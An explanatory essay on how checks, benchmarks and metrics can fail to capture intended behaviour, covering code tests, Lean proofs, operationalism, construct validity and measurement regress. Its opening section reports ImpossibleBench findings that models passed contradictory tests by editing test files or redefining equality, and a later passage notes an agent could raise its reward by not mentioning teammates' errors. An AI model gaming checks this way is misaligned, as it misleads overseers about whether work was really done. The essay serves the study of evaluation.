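Tests can also accept work that they should reject. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures how often models exploit this. It takes programming problems from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so every pass is a case of reward hacking.

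When researchers changed one expected result in each SWE-bench problem, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The models' methods ranged from crude ones, such as editing the test file, to ingenious ones, such as redefining equality so that the test's comparison came out true. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero.

The contradictions were artificial and the models are now more than a year old, so the 76% is weak evidence of how often a current model cheats on ordinary work. But the design avoids a problem with most studies of reward hacking, in which someone has to judge whether a particular pass was legitimate.

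A model can exploit tests it can see, but hiding them is fair only if the description contains everything they check. If the tests require a function called `get_annotation` and the description doesn't mention it, a programmer who can't see the tests has no way to know to use that name.

### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

Even good tests miss a lot of what programmers care about. A change can work perfectly and still be so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. The benchmark measures whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would merge the model's work.

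Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers whether code behaves correctly, breaks existing functions, is cleanly written and follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison.

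Asking whether a change should be merged reintroduces judgement. Maintainers have to choose the criteria, and a person or a model has to decide whether each change meets them. Two maintainers of the same project might disagree about whether code is clean enough. Maintainers who write the rubric in advance may also discover a new criterion when they see an actual change, as the people who built checks for language models' outputs did.

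SWE-bench relied on judgement too, because the developers who fixed each bug chose what to test. But they wrote the tests for their own fix and had no reason to allow for other fixes. FrontierCode measures something closer to what people want from a change. Maintainers are also better placed than a panel of strangers to say what the intended behaviour is, because they decide what the project accepts. But a pass no longer has a single meaning that anyone can check by running a program.

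### What a Lean proof establishes

Software tests try a limited number of inputs, while a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check the proofs. A person or model supplies a formal statement, the definitions it uses, and a proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that every step is valid. A proof that passes shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, which Lean assumes without proof.

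This is a much stronger guarantee than the other two checkers offer, as long as the kernel works. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in a slightly outdated version of nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the kernel bug.

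In the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a researcher on proof assistants doubts the value of second checkers and knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura would reply that fooling both the kernel and nanoda took two distinct bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

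Deliberate exploitation seems to be rare so far. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

### The statement and the proof

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement means what they had in mind.

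Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c be any elements of ℕ, which includes zero in Lean. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake, but other mistakes make the proof easier. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a bad translation of the fact that every prime above 2 is odd: "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd." The statement is vacuously true because 4 is not prime. Lean accepts the proof, even though it shows nothing about primes.

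A difficult proof is some evidence that the formal statement is right. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of all the unusual groups. The author calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a faulty definition had added an extra group, the statement would be true but a bit weaker, and it could still be proved.

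#### How faithful the translations are

Language models now write most of these translations. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Today's models are far more capable, but their translations still don't always match the original completely. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, around 38 of these, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

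This measures incomplete coverage more than mistranslation, and OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. The incomplete coverage does not cast doubt on the papers, but it does mean that a paper can come with a Lean proof even though Lean has not checked its main theorem.

Misstatements matter less in training than when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. According to the lecture, AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from about a million machine-translated competition problems, far more than people could have checked. If a translation is wrong but still takes work to prove, the model gets practice at proving things. If the error makes the problem trivial, it only wastes an exercise.

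A formal proof may also not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. A model that translates a proof succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is still proved, but the check doesn't support the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't establish how often a careful translation of one theorem goes wrong.

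Mathematicians often want to know why a result is true, as well as whether it is. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used an internal AI model to produce a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous amount of Lean code. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects that working out the proof's strategy will take some time.

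### Two proofs and one written problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as air and water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is an outside force such as gravity. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

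The official version is more particular. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, sets out four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
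| C | All of space | Any smooth force that fades away | Some start and some force have no smooth solution that lasts forever |
| D | A repeating pattern | A smooth force that fades over time | The same |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, the two of the problem's four statements that say fluids can break down. In the proof, a fluid begins at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it forms a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster. OpenAI had given all four statements to its AI agents, asking some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the proof as a solution, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an outside force meets the criteria.

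It does, because C and D explicitly allow a force. The same proof would not have settled a problem made up of only A and B, since a fluid that breaks down when pushed might stay smooth when left alone. Fefferman explains that the statements were chosen to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

The requirement that the force f be smooth is just as important. Without it, anyone could choose a flow that blows up and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. It is hard to keep f smooth even at the moment of blow-up, and OpenAI's proof does so by making enormous terms cancel almost exactly. A Lean statement that required f to be smooth only up to that moment would look much the same but be easy to prove.

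In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, the case that the September proof had left open. The new proof was also checked in Lean. It would have satisfied the official problem too, because zero counts as a smooth force.

Even the official text needed errata, which add the previously implicit condition that the pressure in the repeating version must also repeat. Other mathematicians would have asked a different question. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) describes an approach associated with Olga Ladyzhenskaya, in which the main question is whether the equations determine a single future for the fluid. Knowing that a flow can blow up does not answer this, because there might still be only one suitable way for it to continue afterwards.

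### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

The Navier–Stokes problem had a precise statement that the formal version could follow. Experts had more to check for Yang–Mills, another Millennium problem. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who withheld it from the public while they reviewed it. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

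Later that month Douglas and colleagues reported that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but the hard part was deciding "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its result was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The kernel could not have detected this, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid.

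The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The construction was correct, but the original test was flawed because it might also have accepted something other than Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to know what physicists mean by that term to see the flaw. The five experts also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on, a problem Lean cannot detect.

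## Whether a metric can define the behaviour it measures

Operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in the 1920s, holds that a concept means no more than the procedure that measures it. This view challenges the assumption, made by the committee that reviewed the Yang–Mills proof, that a formal test can fail to capture what physicists mean by a theory. If Bridgman was right, reward design needs no independent grounding, because a fitness metric F that defines the intended behaviour cannot misjudge it.

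### Bridgman's gauges and rulers

Bridgman won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work at Harvard on matter under extreme pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge failed before he got there. So he had to decide what "pressure" meant in a range where nobody could measure it.

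Bridgman built new gauges to measure high pressures. *Percy Williams Bridgman* (Kemble and Birch, 1970) describes one from 1911 that balanced a fluid's pressure against a free piston. It worked up to 13,000 kilograms per square centimetre, roughly 13,000 times atmospheric pressure. Bridgman used it to calibrate a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes with pressure. An earlier researcher had found that the change was proportional to pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres, and Bridgman showed that this held to at least 12,000 kilograms per square centimetre. The coil was more convenient than the piston because it fitted inside a sealed vessel.

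Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, turned this way of working into a claim about meaning: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a house by laying a rod along it end to end and counting the lengths. Surveyors measure a large piece of land by laying a tape along one base line and calculating the other distances from angles between lines of sight, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Nobody can measure the distance to the moon with a rod.

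Bridgman called the first kind of length "tactual" and the second "optical". He argued that two different procedures define two different concepts, which strictly should have separate names. We may use one name for convenience if the procedures give the same numbers wherever we can use both, but more accurate measurements might one day show that their results differ.

Bridgman wanted to spare physicists another shock like relativity. They had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, and Einstein showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that anyone who had asked how to measure simultaneity would have allowed for this possibility. People go wrong when they apply a concept to new cases without noticing that the old procedure for measuring it no longer applies. This can happen with "running" when a simulated body is trained.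 On an athletics track, a person's forward speed is a fair guide to whether they are running, but a simulated body can reach the same speed by squat jumping.

Bridgman later softened his claim. In 1938 he said that calling concepts synonymous with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He counted pencil-and-paper calculations as operations, and he accepted theoretical concepts that connect with instruments only indirectly. In a 1939 talk he said that a scientist has to keep checking that the work does what he or she wants. He may have meant only checking that the procedure was followed, but the remark allows for a purpose that the procedure could fail to serve.

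### If F defines the task

The strict version, in which a metric fully defines the behaviour it measures, has odd consequences for reward design. Holding a kettle's spout close enough to a bucket would count as pouring, because F tests only the spout's distance from the bucket. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, but under the strict version this would be impossible, because solving a problem would simply mean passing its tests.

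If a metric defined the behaviour it measures, each new metric would define a new task. LEARN-Opt measures running by average speed, and ROOT multiplies speed by survival, so the instruction to run as fast as possible would refer to two unrelated tasks. A designer who changed the metric after watching a robot fall over would have switched to another task, and nobody could say that the second metric was better than the first.

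Strict operationalism has some appeal for people who compare methods. R2E scored higher than Eureka on the same metrics, and on the strict view that settles the comparison. But the developers of these systems do not hold the strict view. Ma and colleagues call F the "holistic ground-truth metric", as a strict operationalist could, but they also say that it may not fully match human intent, which strict operationalism rules out.

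The operationalist might reply that human intent is a separate concept, which Ma's team measured by asking 20 people to choose between videos. On that view, the robot most of them chose is good at a different task, and its lower speed is irrelevant. But Bridgman himself advised finding what a term means by "observing what a man does with it". In practice, Ma's team treats F as a stand-in for something else, because they asked people which robot they preferred after F had already ranked the two, and presented the answer as a sign that human feedback produces better-aligned behaviour.

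The philosopher Uljana Feest describes a milder operationalism that fits what they do. She argues that many psychologists meant their operational definitions to be partial and temporary, as a way to start an investigation. On this view, F can serve as ground truth during a search and still be corrected afterwards. This makes Ma's two statements consistent, but only if we give up the idea that F cannot be wrong.

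### Finding fault with a measurement

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, so nobody can ask whether it works. Bridgman's own results show the problem. He put the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre, a figure he and many later researchers used to calibrate their gauges. A 1963 measurement with more elaborate apparatus gave 7,715.6. Kemble and Birch describe the difference as a possible error of 1% in Bridgman's value. A strict operationalist would have to say that the later team, using a different method, had measured something else.

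The philosopher Carl Hempel worried that the view would fragment science by creating a new concept of length or temperature for every method of measuring it. In reward design, even tightening the kettle's threshold from 0.05 to 0.04 would create a new task, and we would have no reason to expect a reward for one task to help with the other.

People can also find fault with a measurement before they have a better one. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns too hot for mercury thermometers, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, it put his air furnace at 21,877 degrees and the melting point of cast iron more than 5,000 degrees above the heat at which iron can be welded. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that iron is already starting to melt when it welds. He added that anyone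 who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, but Wedgwood's figures put its melting point far above that heat.

Daniell based his objection on what people do with hot things, such as burning fuel, forging iron and ruining crucibles. The person who objected to the squat jump was in much the same position, because they had no rival formula but knew a lot about running. Hasok Chang, who tells the Wedgwood story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it to defend a looser operationalism, in which many practical operations besides measurement give a concept its meaning.

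Bridgman's 1927 book distinguishes theoretical concepts that we can reach by several physically distinct operations from those that we can reach only by the operations that define them. He thought that stress inside a solid body belonged to the first group and the electric field to the second, and that being able to reach something in several ways is a large part of what we mean by calling it real. Good running would also belong to the first group, because we can study it through foot contacts, energy use, video from several angles or comments from a runner.

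### Construct validity

Psychologists had a similar problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term "construct" for a quality that a test is supposed to measure but that no available criterion fully defines. In one of their examples, an experimenter can define hunger as the time since an animal last ate, but a researcher interested in the body's need for food will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

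Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct, and researchers establish it by testing many predictions. Suppose scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Test X might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with how badly painful shocks disrupt the students' thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with the students' career aims. That pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connects a construct with observations and with other constructs a nomological network.

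Sometimes the evidence gives rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in test scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, the square is 36%. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. The lower limit is tentative, because the test might share something other than creativity with the laboratory task.

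Their remarks on coaching apply almost directly to reinforcement learning. If coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test can still be considered a measure of intellectual ability as long as their work at school improves too, but it is a poor measure if only the scores rise. Training coaches a policy on its reward, so we can ask whether the policy's behaviour improved or only its score. When Rentschler and Roberts trained a model against a judge for too long, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Until then the judge had agreed well with the answer key, so a validity study done before training would have missed the problem.

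The method works only if people roughly agree on what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while the other includes hidden hostility. The evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The same could happen with sportsmanship if one person thinks only of collisions and another also thinks of blocking, and more data on the agents would not settle their disagreement.

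Later writers disagreed about what validity belongs to. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that it belongs to the interpretation and use of test scores, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Denny Borsboom and colleagues replied in 2004 that it belongs to the test itself, which is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores.

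Under both accounts, forward velocity would be a valid measure of a robot's speed but not of how well it runs. The two accounts differ more over sportsmanship. Borsboom's account requires that a real attribute of the racing agent cause its score, and it isn't obvious that an agent has any such attribute beyond driving in ways people consider fair. Messick's account requires only that the evidence support what we conclude from the score, which is easier to apply when the standard comes from people's wishes.

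### What a benchmark score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply validity theory to machine learning benchmarks. They regard the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's describing what validity is and the other describing how to argue for it. For their own purposes they use the second, in a form developed by Michael Kane. Their basic scheme is

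measurement + assumptions → conclusion

A researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, looks for evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Broader conclusions need more assumptions.

One of their case studies is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. That conclusion takes three steps:

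| Step | What it assumes | Evidence from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Models would do as well on new images of the same kind | On a recreated version of the dataset, models did 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same |
| Extrapolation | Models would do as well on other image benchmarks | Scores often drop sharply, but rankings mostly hold |
| Conceptualisation | The benchmark captures what image classification is | About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one |

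The metric itself causes some of the trouble in the last row. A model gets five guesses per image and passes if one matches the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model could pass by guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. Another could fail by guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even though all are reasonable guesses for a dog sitting in a street.

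Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere. Eureka is harder to defend by limiting its claims to rankings. Its five fresh training runs support generalisation to further runs on the same task, but the conceptualisation step, from moving fast to running well, is weak. This matters for rankings because Eureka's search uses F to rank candidates, and in the one comparison with people's preferences, F put the two humanoids in the opposite order.

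They also discuss turning a score into a decision, which requires a rule that reflects how much each outcome matters, treats groups fairly and causes no wider harm. EvoNav's seven metrics can show that a robot hits fewer people but gets in their way more often. A hospital would still need such a rule to decide whether to allow the robot in its corridors.

### Mentioning an error and making one

In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents hallucinated, or made false statements, more often when they could read everything their teammates wrote. The rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658, and he called this contamination. He withdrew the claim later that year in a revised version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026).

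In these experiments, three agents plan a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions name the wrong city. A model judge compares what each agent writes with six true facts and flags every fact that the text contradicts. In the later runs that Rodrigues re-examined, any statement incompatible with a fact counted as a contradiction. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task said Barcelona, the judge could flag a wrong destination. The agents had been instructed to point out such discrepancies, so the judge was counting it against them when they followed their instructions.

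Rodrigues could not re-score the June runs, because they had saved only the judge's summaries. He used a later, unpublished set of runs in which the original judge had found an even larger increase, from 0.289 to 0.554. Three judge models from different companies checked each fact and recorded whether the agent asserted a wrong value as its own or only attributed it to someone else. These are the average shares of facts in each category:

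| Wrong values | No messages between agents | Agents read all of one another's outputs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Only attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Total mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

These runs show no sign that sharing made the agents assert more errors (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.046 to +0.004). In 49 of 50 outputs, the booking agent's teammates attributed the wrong city to another source, and in the remaining one they gave the right city.

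A better judge would not have prevented the mistake, because the fault lay in the question. When Rodrigues counted mentions, the three new judges reproduced most of the original increase. They also agreed fairly well about which errors an agent had asserted, but people have not yet checked their labels, and only ten of the trials had full sharing. In later trials with two Claude models as judges, the change in asserted errors was −0.051 if both judges had to agree and +0.016 if one was enough. Some contamination remains possible, though probably much less than the original judge's figures suggested.

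A strict operationalist would say that "hallucination" meant whatever the first judge flagged, so the original rates were correct. But counting mentions and counting assertions are different procedures, so Bridgman's rule would give them different names. A researcher who followed it would have been less likely to mistake a rise in one for a rise in the other. The distinction would matter even more in training, because an agent whose reward fell whenever it mentioned a wrong value could raise its score by not mentioning its teammates' mistakes.

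### Goals that people can stipulate

Operationalism works best when people choose the goal and the measure together. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a practical operation can sometimes supply a criterion beyond question, and that the behaviour in a test may be an end in itself. For example, when a driver alone on a circuit tries to set the lowest lap time, the time is the goal, not evidence of some hidden quality the driver wants. If a team commissions an agent to set the lowest time and it does, nobody can sensibly object that it wasn't really fast.

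Even this goal involves more than the number on a clock. The clock might be faulty, and what the team wanted was a short time, not a low reading. The agent might also cut a corner. The team can rule that out with a condition:

minimise T, subject to O = 0

where T is the lap time and O is the time spent off the track. The condition is easy to state because the track has edges and the rules say where they are.

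Racing against other cars is harder. The organisers can add a limit on contact, C ≤ c, but nothing about racing fast determines what c should be. The *Gran Turismo* team took its limits from an earlier agent. A league could announce a figure, as a government sets a speed limit, and any agent within it would be legal. A legal agent could still be unsporting, for example by braking in front of an opponent for no reason and forcing the other car off the track without touching it. The league could ban unnecessary braking, but somebody would have to decide which braking was necessary, and human racing leaves many such decisions to stewards.

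We can test whether a metric defines a goal by imagining an agent that meets every written condition and asking whether the person who commissioned it could still reasonably say it had failed. For a solo lap within the track limits, they almost never could. For sportsmanship they could, so contact time is only evidence of sportsmanship, and someone has to check how good that evidence is. The humanoid's task falls in between, because "as fast as possible" makes speed the goal but "run" adds a condition that speed cannot define.

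It also matters who defines success. A benchmark's designers can decide what counts as success on it, and they may be fully satisfied with a robot that throws a package onto its target, but a warehouse that buys the robot has not agreed to their definition.

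## The regress of checking one measure by another

The time an agent spends touching other cars is evidence of sportsmanship only if agents that touch other cars less also tend to drive more fairly. Checking this requires another way to tell which agents drive fairly, and that method needs checking too, a problem the first people to measure temperature also faced.

### Which thermometer is right?

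The philosopher Hasok Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, sets it out in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X in terms of Y: X = f(Y).
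4. We cannot test that law by experiment, because we would need to know both Y and X, and X is what we are trying to find out how to measure.

Take three thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. Mark each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. They agree at the two ends and disagree in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
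|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal divisions on the glass represent equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly, and at most one of these three liquids does. The obvious way to find out which, if any, does is to warm them all in equal steps of temperature, but measuring those steps requires a thermometer.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water must produce a mixture at exactly the halfway temperature. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

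De Luc's calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water was of little use until someone had settled that point. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and a rival theory implied that they were cooler. An experiment to decide between the two theories would have had to measure degrees. Physicists now appeal to the theory of ideal gases, but Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that we seem to need a trustworthy thermometer to know that a gas behaves ideally.

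Reward design has the same structure. X is how well a policy does what people intended, Y is something the simulator records, and the fitness metric F is a guess at the law that connects them. In Eureka's kettle task, Y is the distance from the spout to the bucket, and F assumes that a small distance means the robot has poured the water. That assumption is easier to test than De Luc's, because anyone can look in the bucket. Sportsmanship is more like temperature, because people see cars brake and touch but have to infer whether the driving was fair.

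### Clocks, rods and coordination

Bridgman found a similar circle in the measurement of time. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that light from a heavy body such as the sun shifts towards the red, if a vibrating atom counts as a clock. Bridgman asked, "how do we know that the atom is a clock" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If physicists observe the shift, they may have confirmed the theory, shown that atoms are clocks, or found some other connection between atoms and the rest of nature. In the last case, the theory could be false and atoms might not be clocks. More generally, physicists use clocks to establish the laws of motion, and they trust a clock because of the laws that govern its mechanism.

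The general difficulty is how to connect a quantity in a theory with a procedure that measures it, which philosophers call the problem of coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* treats this and the problem of nomic measurement as two names for the same circularity. We cannot use a theory to determine which standard is most accurate, because we must choose a standard before we can apply the theory to particular things.

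Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly. Until people choose a standard liquid, "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning. Hans Reichenbach said something similar about length in 1927. We assume that a measuring rod stays the same length when we move it, but no experiment could confirm this, since a force that stretched everything in the same proportion would leave every comparison unchanged. Reichenbach called the assumption a coordinative definition, meaning a rule that people adopt.

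Adopting a rule breaks the circle, but it makes the choice of standard look arbitrary and permanent. Scientists choose standards partly on evidence and replace them with ones they consider more accurate. Bas van Fraassen argues that the circle seems vicious only to someone who wants a starting point with no presuppositions. On his view, we cannot answer "What is X?" separately from "What counts as measuring X?", and people refine their answers to both together.

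### The regress as an argument

The measurement regress is the problem that checking one measure requires another, which needs checking in turn. For intended behaviour it rests on four premises:

1. A measure deserves trust only if someone has checked it.
2. Checking a measure requires access to the intended behaviour that does not rely on that measure.
3. All access to intended behaviour is itself a measure.
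4. A measure that does not deserve trust cannot make another one trustworthy.

If all four premises are true, no measure deserves trust unless a second one does, and the second needs a third. "Measure" has to include formulas, model judges and a person's glance at a video. In a narrower sense the third premise would be false, because people often look at a robot without measuring anything. But a glance can be mistaken, as it was when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, so it is fair to ask for a check on it too. A strict operationalist would reject the second premise, since on that view there is no intended behaviour beyond the measure.

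The running humanoid shows how the chain of checks can grow. GPT-4 writes a reward, and the team checks it by training a policy and scoring it on F, which is forward speed. Someone doubts that speed is a good measure of running, so a judge watches the robot and prefers a slower one that stays upright. To check the judge's verdict, the team compares it with the task prompt, "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible." But the prompt could favour either robot, depending on what "run" covers, so the team asks a person, who says a squat jump doesn't count as running. To check that reading, the team would have to ask whoever commissioned the robot, and the commissioner might not have had a view before seeing the robots that the reward produced.

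Each step also adds a chance of error. There are four links between the reward and the person's reading of the prompt. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all four are sound is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

so adding further links of this kind would make the conclusion less certain.

### Three ways the chain can go

The ancient Greek sceptics held that a demand for justification can lead only to an endless chain, a circle, or an unjustified claim. Around the second century, the Indian philosopher Nagarjuna similarly asked what establishes the instruments of knowledge that we use to establish facts.

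Nobody has time for an endless chain of checks, and it might not help anyway. Van Fraassen's *From Vicious Circle to Infinite Regress, and Back Again* suggests why, with the example of a lost person who buys a map that doesn't show where they are. A "You are here" arrow would be no use on a map found in the gutter. A larger map could show a person reading the first map at a certain place and time, but the reader would still have to recognise that person as themselves. Even an infinite series of accurate maps would leave them lost until they could point to one and say "I am there".

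However much detail a task prompt gives about posture, foot contacts and arm movement, somebody still has to look at a particular robot and decide whether the description fits it. Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule lead to much the same conclusion.

Checks can easily become circular by accident. A team might accept a metric because it agrees with a model judge, and accept the judge because it agrees with the metric. If both reward speed and ignore gait, they will agree closely, and comparing them will not reveal the omission.

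The remaining outcome is a stopping point that nobody has checked. Every automated method in reward design has one, which is its ground truth. In Eureka's search, it is F. In the search for a *Gran Turismo* reward, it was largely one researcher's comments on the winning agent. A stopping point can be sensible, because an unchecked claim may still be true and people may have good reason to believe it. The first premise implies that such a stopping point does not deserve trust, which is a reason to doubt the premise.

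### Joseph Weber's detectors

Physicists argued about a real case of this kind in the early 1970s. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint disturbances that Einstein's theory predicts when massive objects accelerate, with a large aluminium bar. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* describes how the bar hung from a wire in a vacuum, with layers of lead and rubber to keep out other vibrations. A passing wave should make the bar ring slightly, and crystals on it would turn the ringing into an electrical signal.

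Noise makes a bar ring too, so Weber compared two bars in different places and looked for peaks that occurred in both at once. He also compared the records with a time delay between them, to see how many matches chance would produce. He reported about seven genuine peaks a day. This was hard to believe, because a universe that gave off so much energy would soon burn up. Six other experiments found no waves. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

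The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, argued that they faced what he called the experimenters' regress. To know what a detector should find, they had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. To know that, they needed a good detector. But a good detector was one that gave the right result, and they did not yet know what the right result was. If a detector found nothing, there might be no waves, or its builders might have made a mistake.

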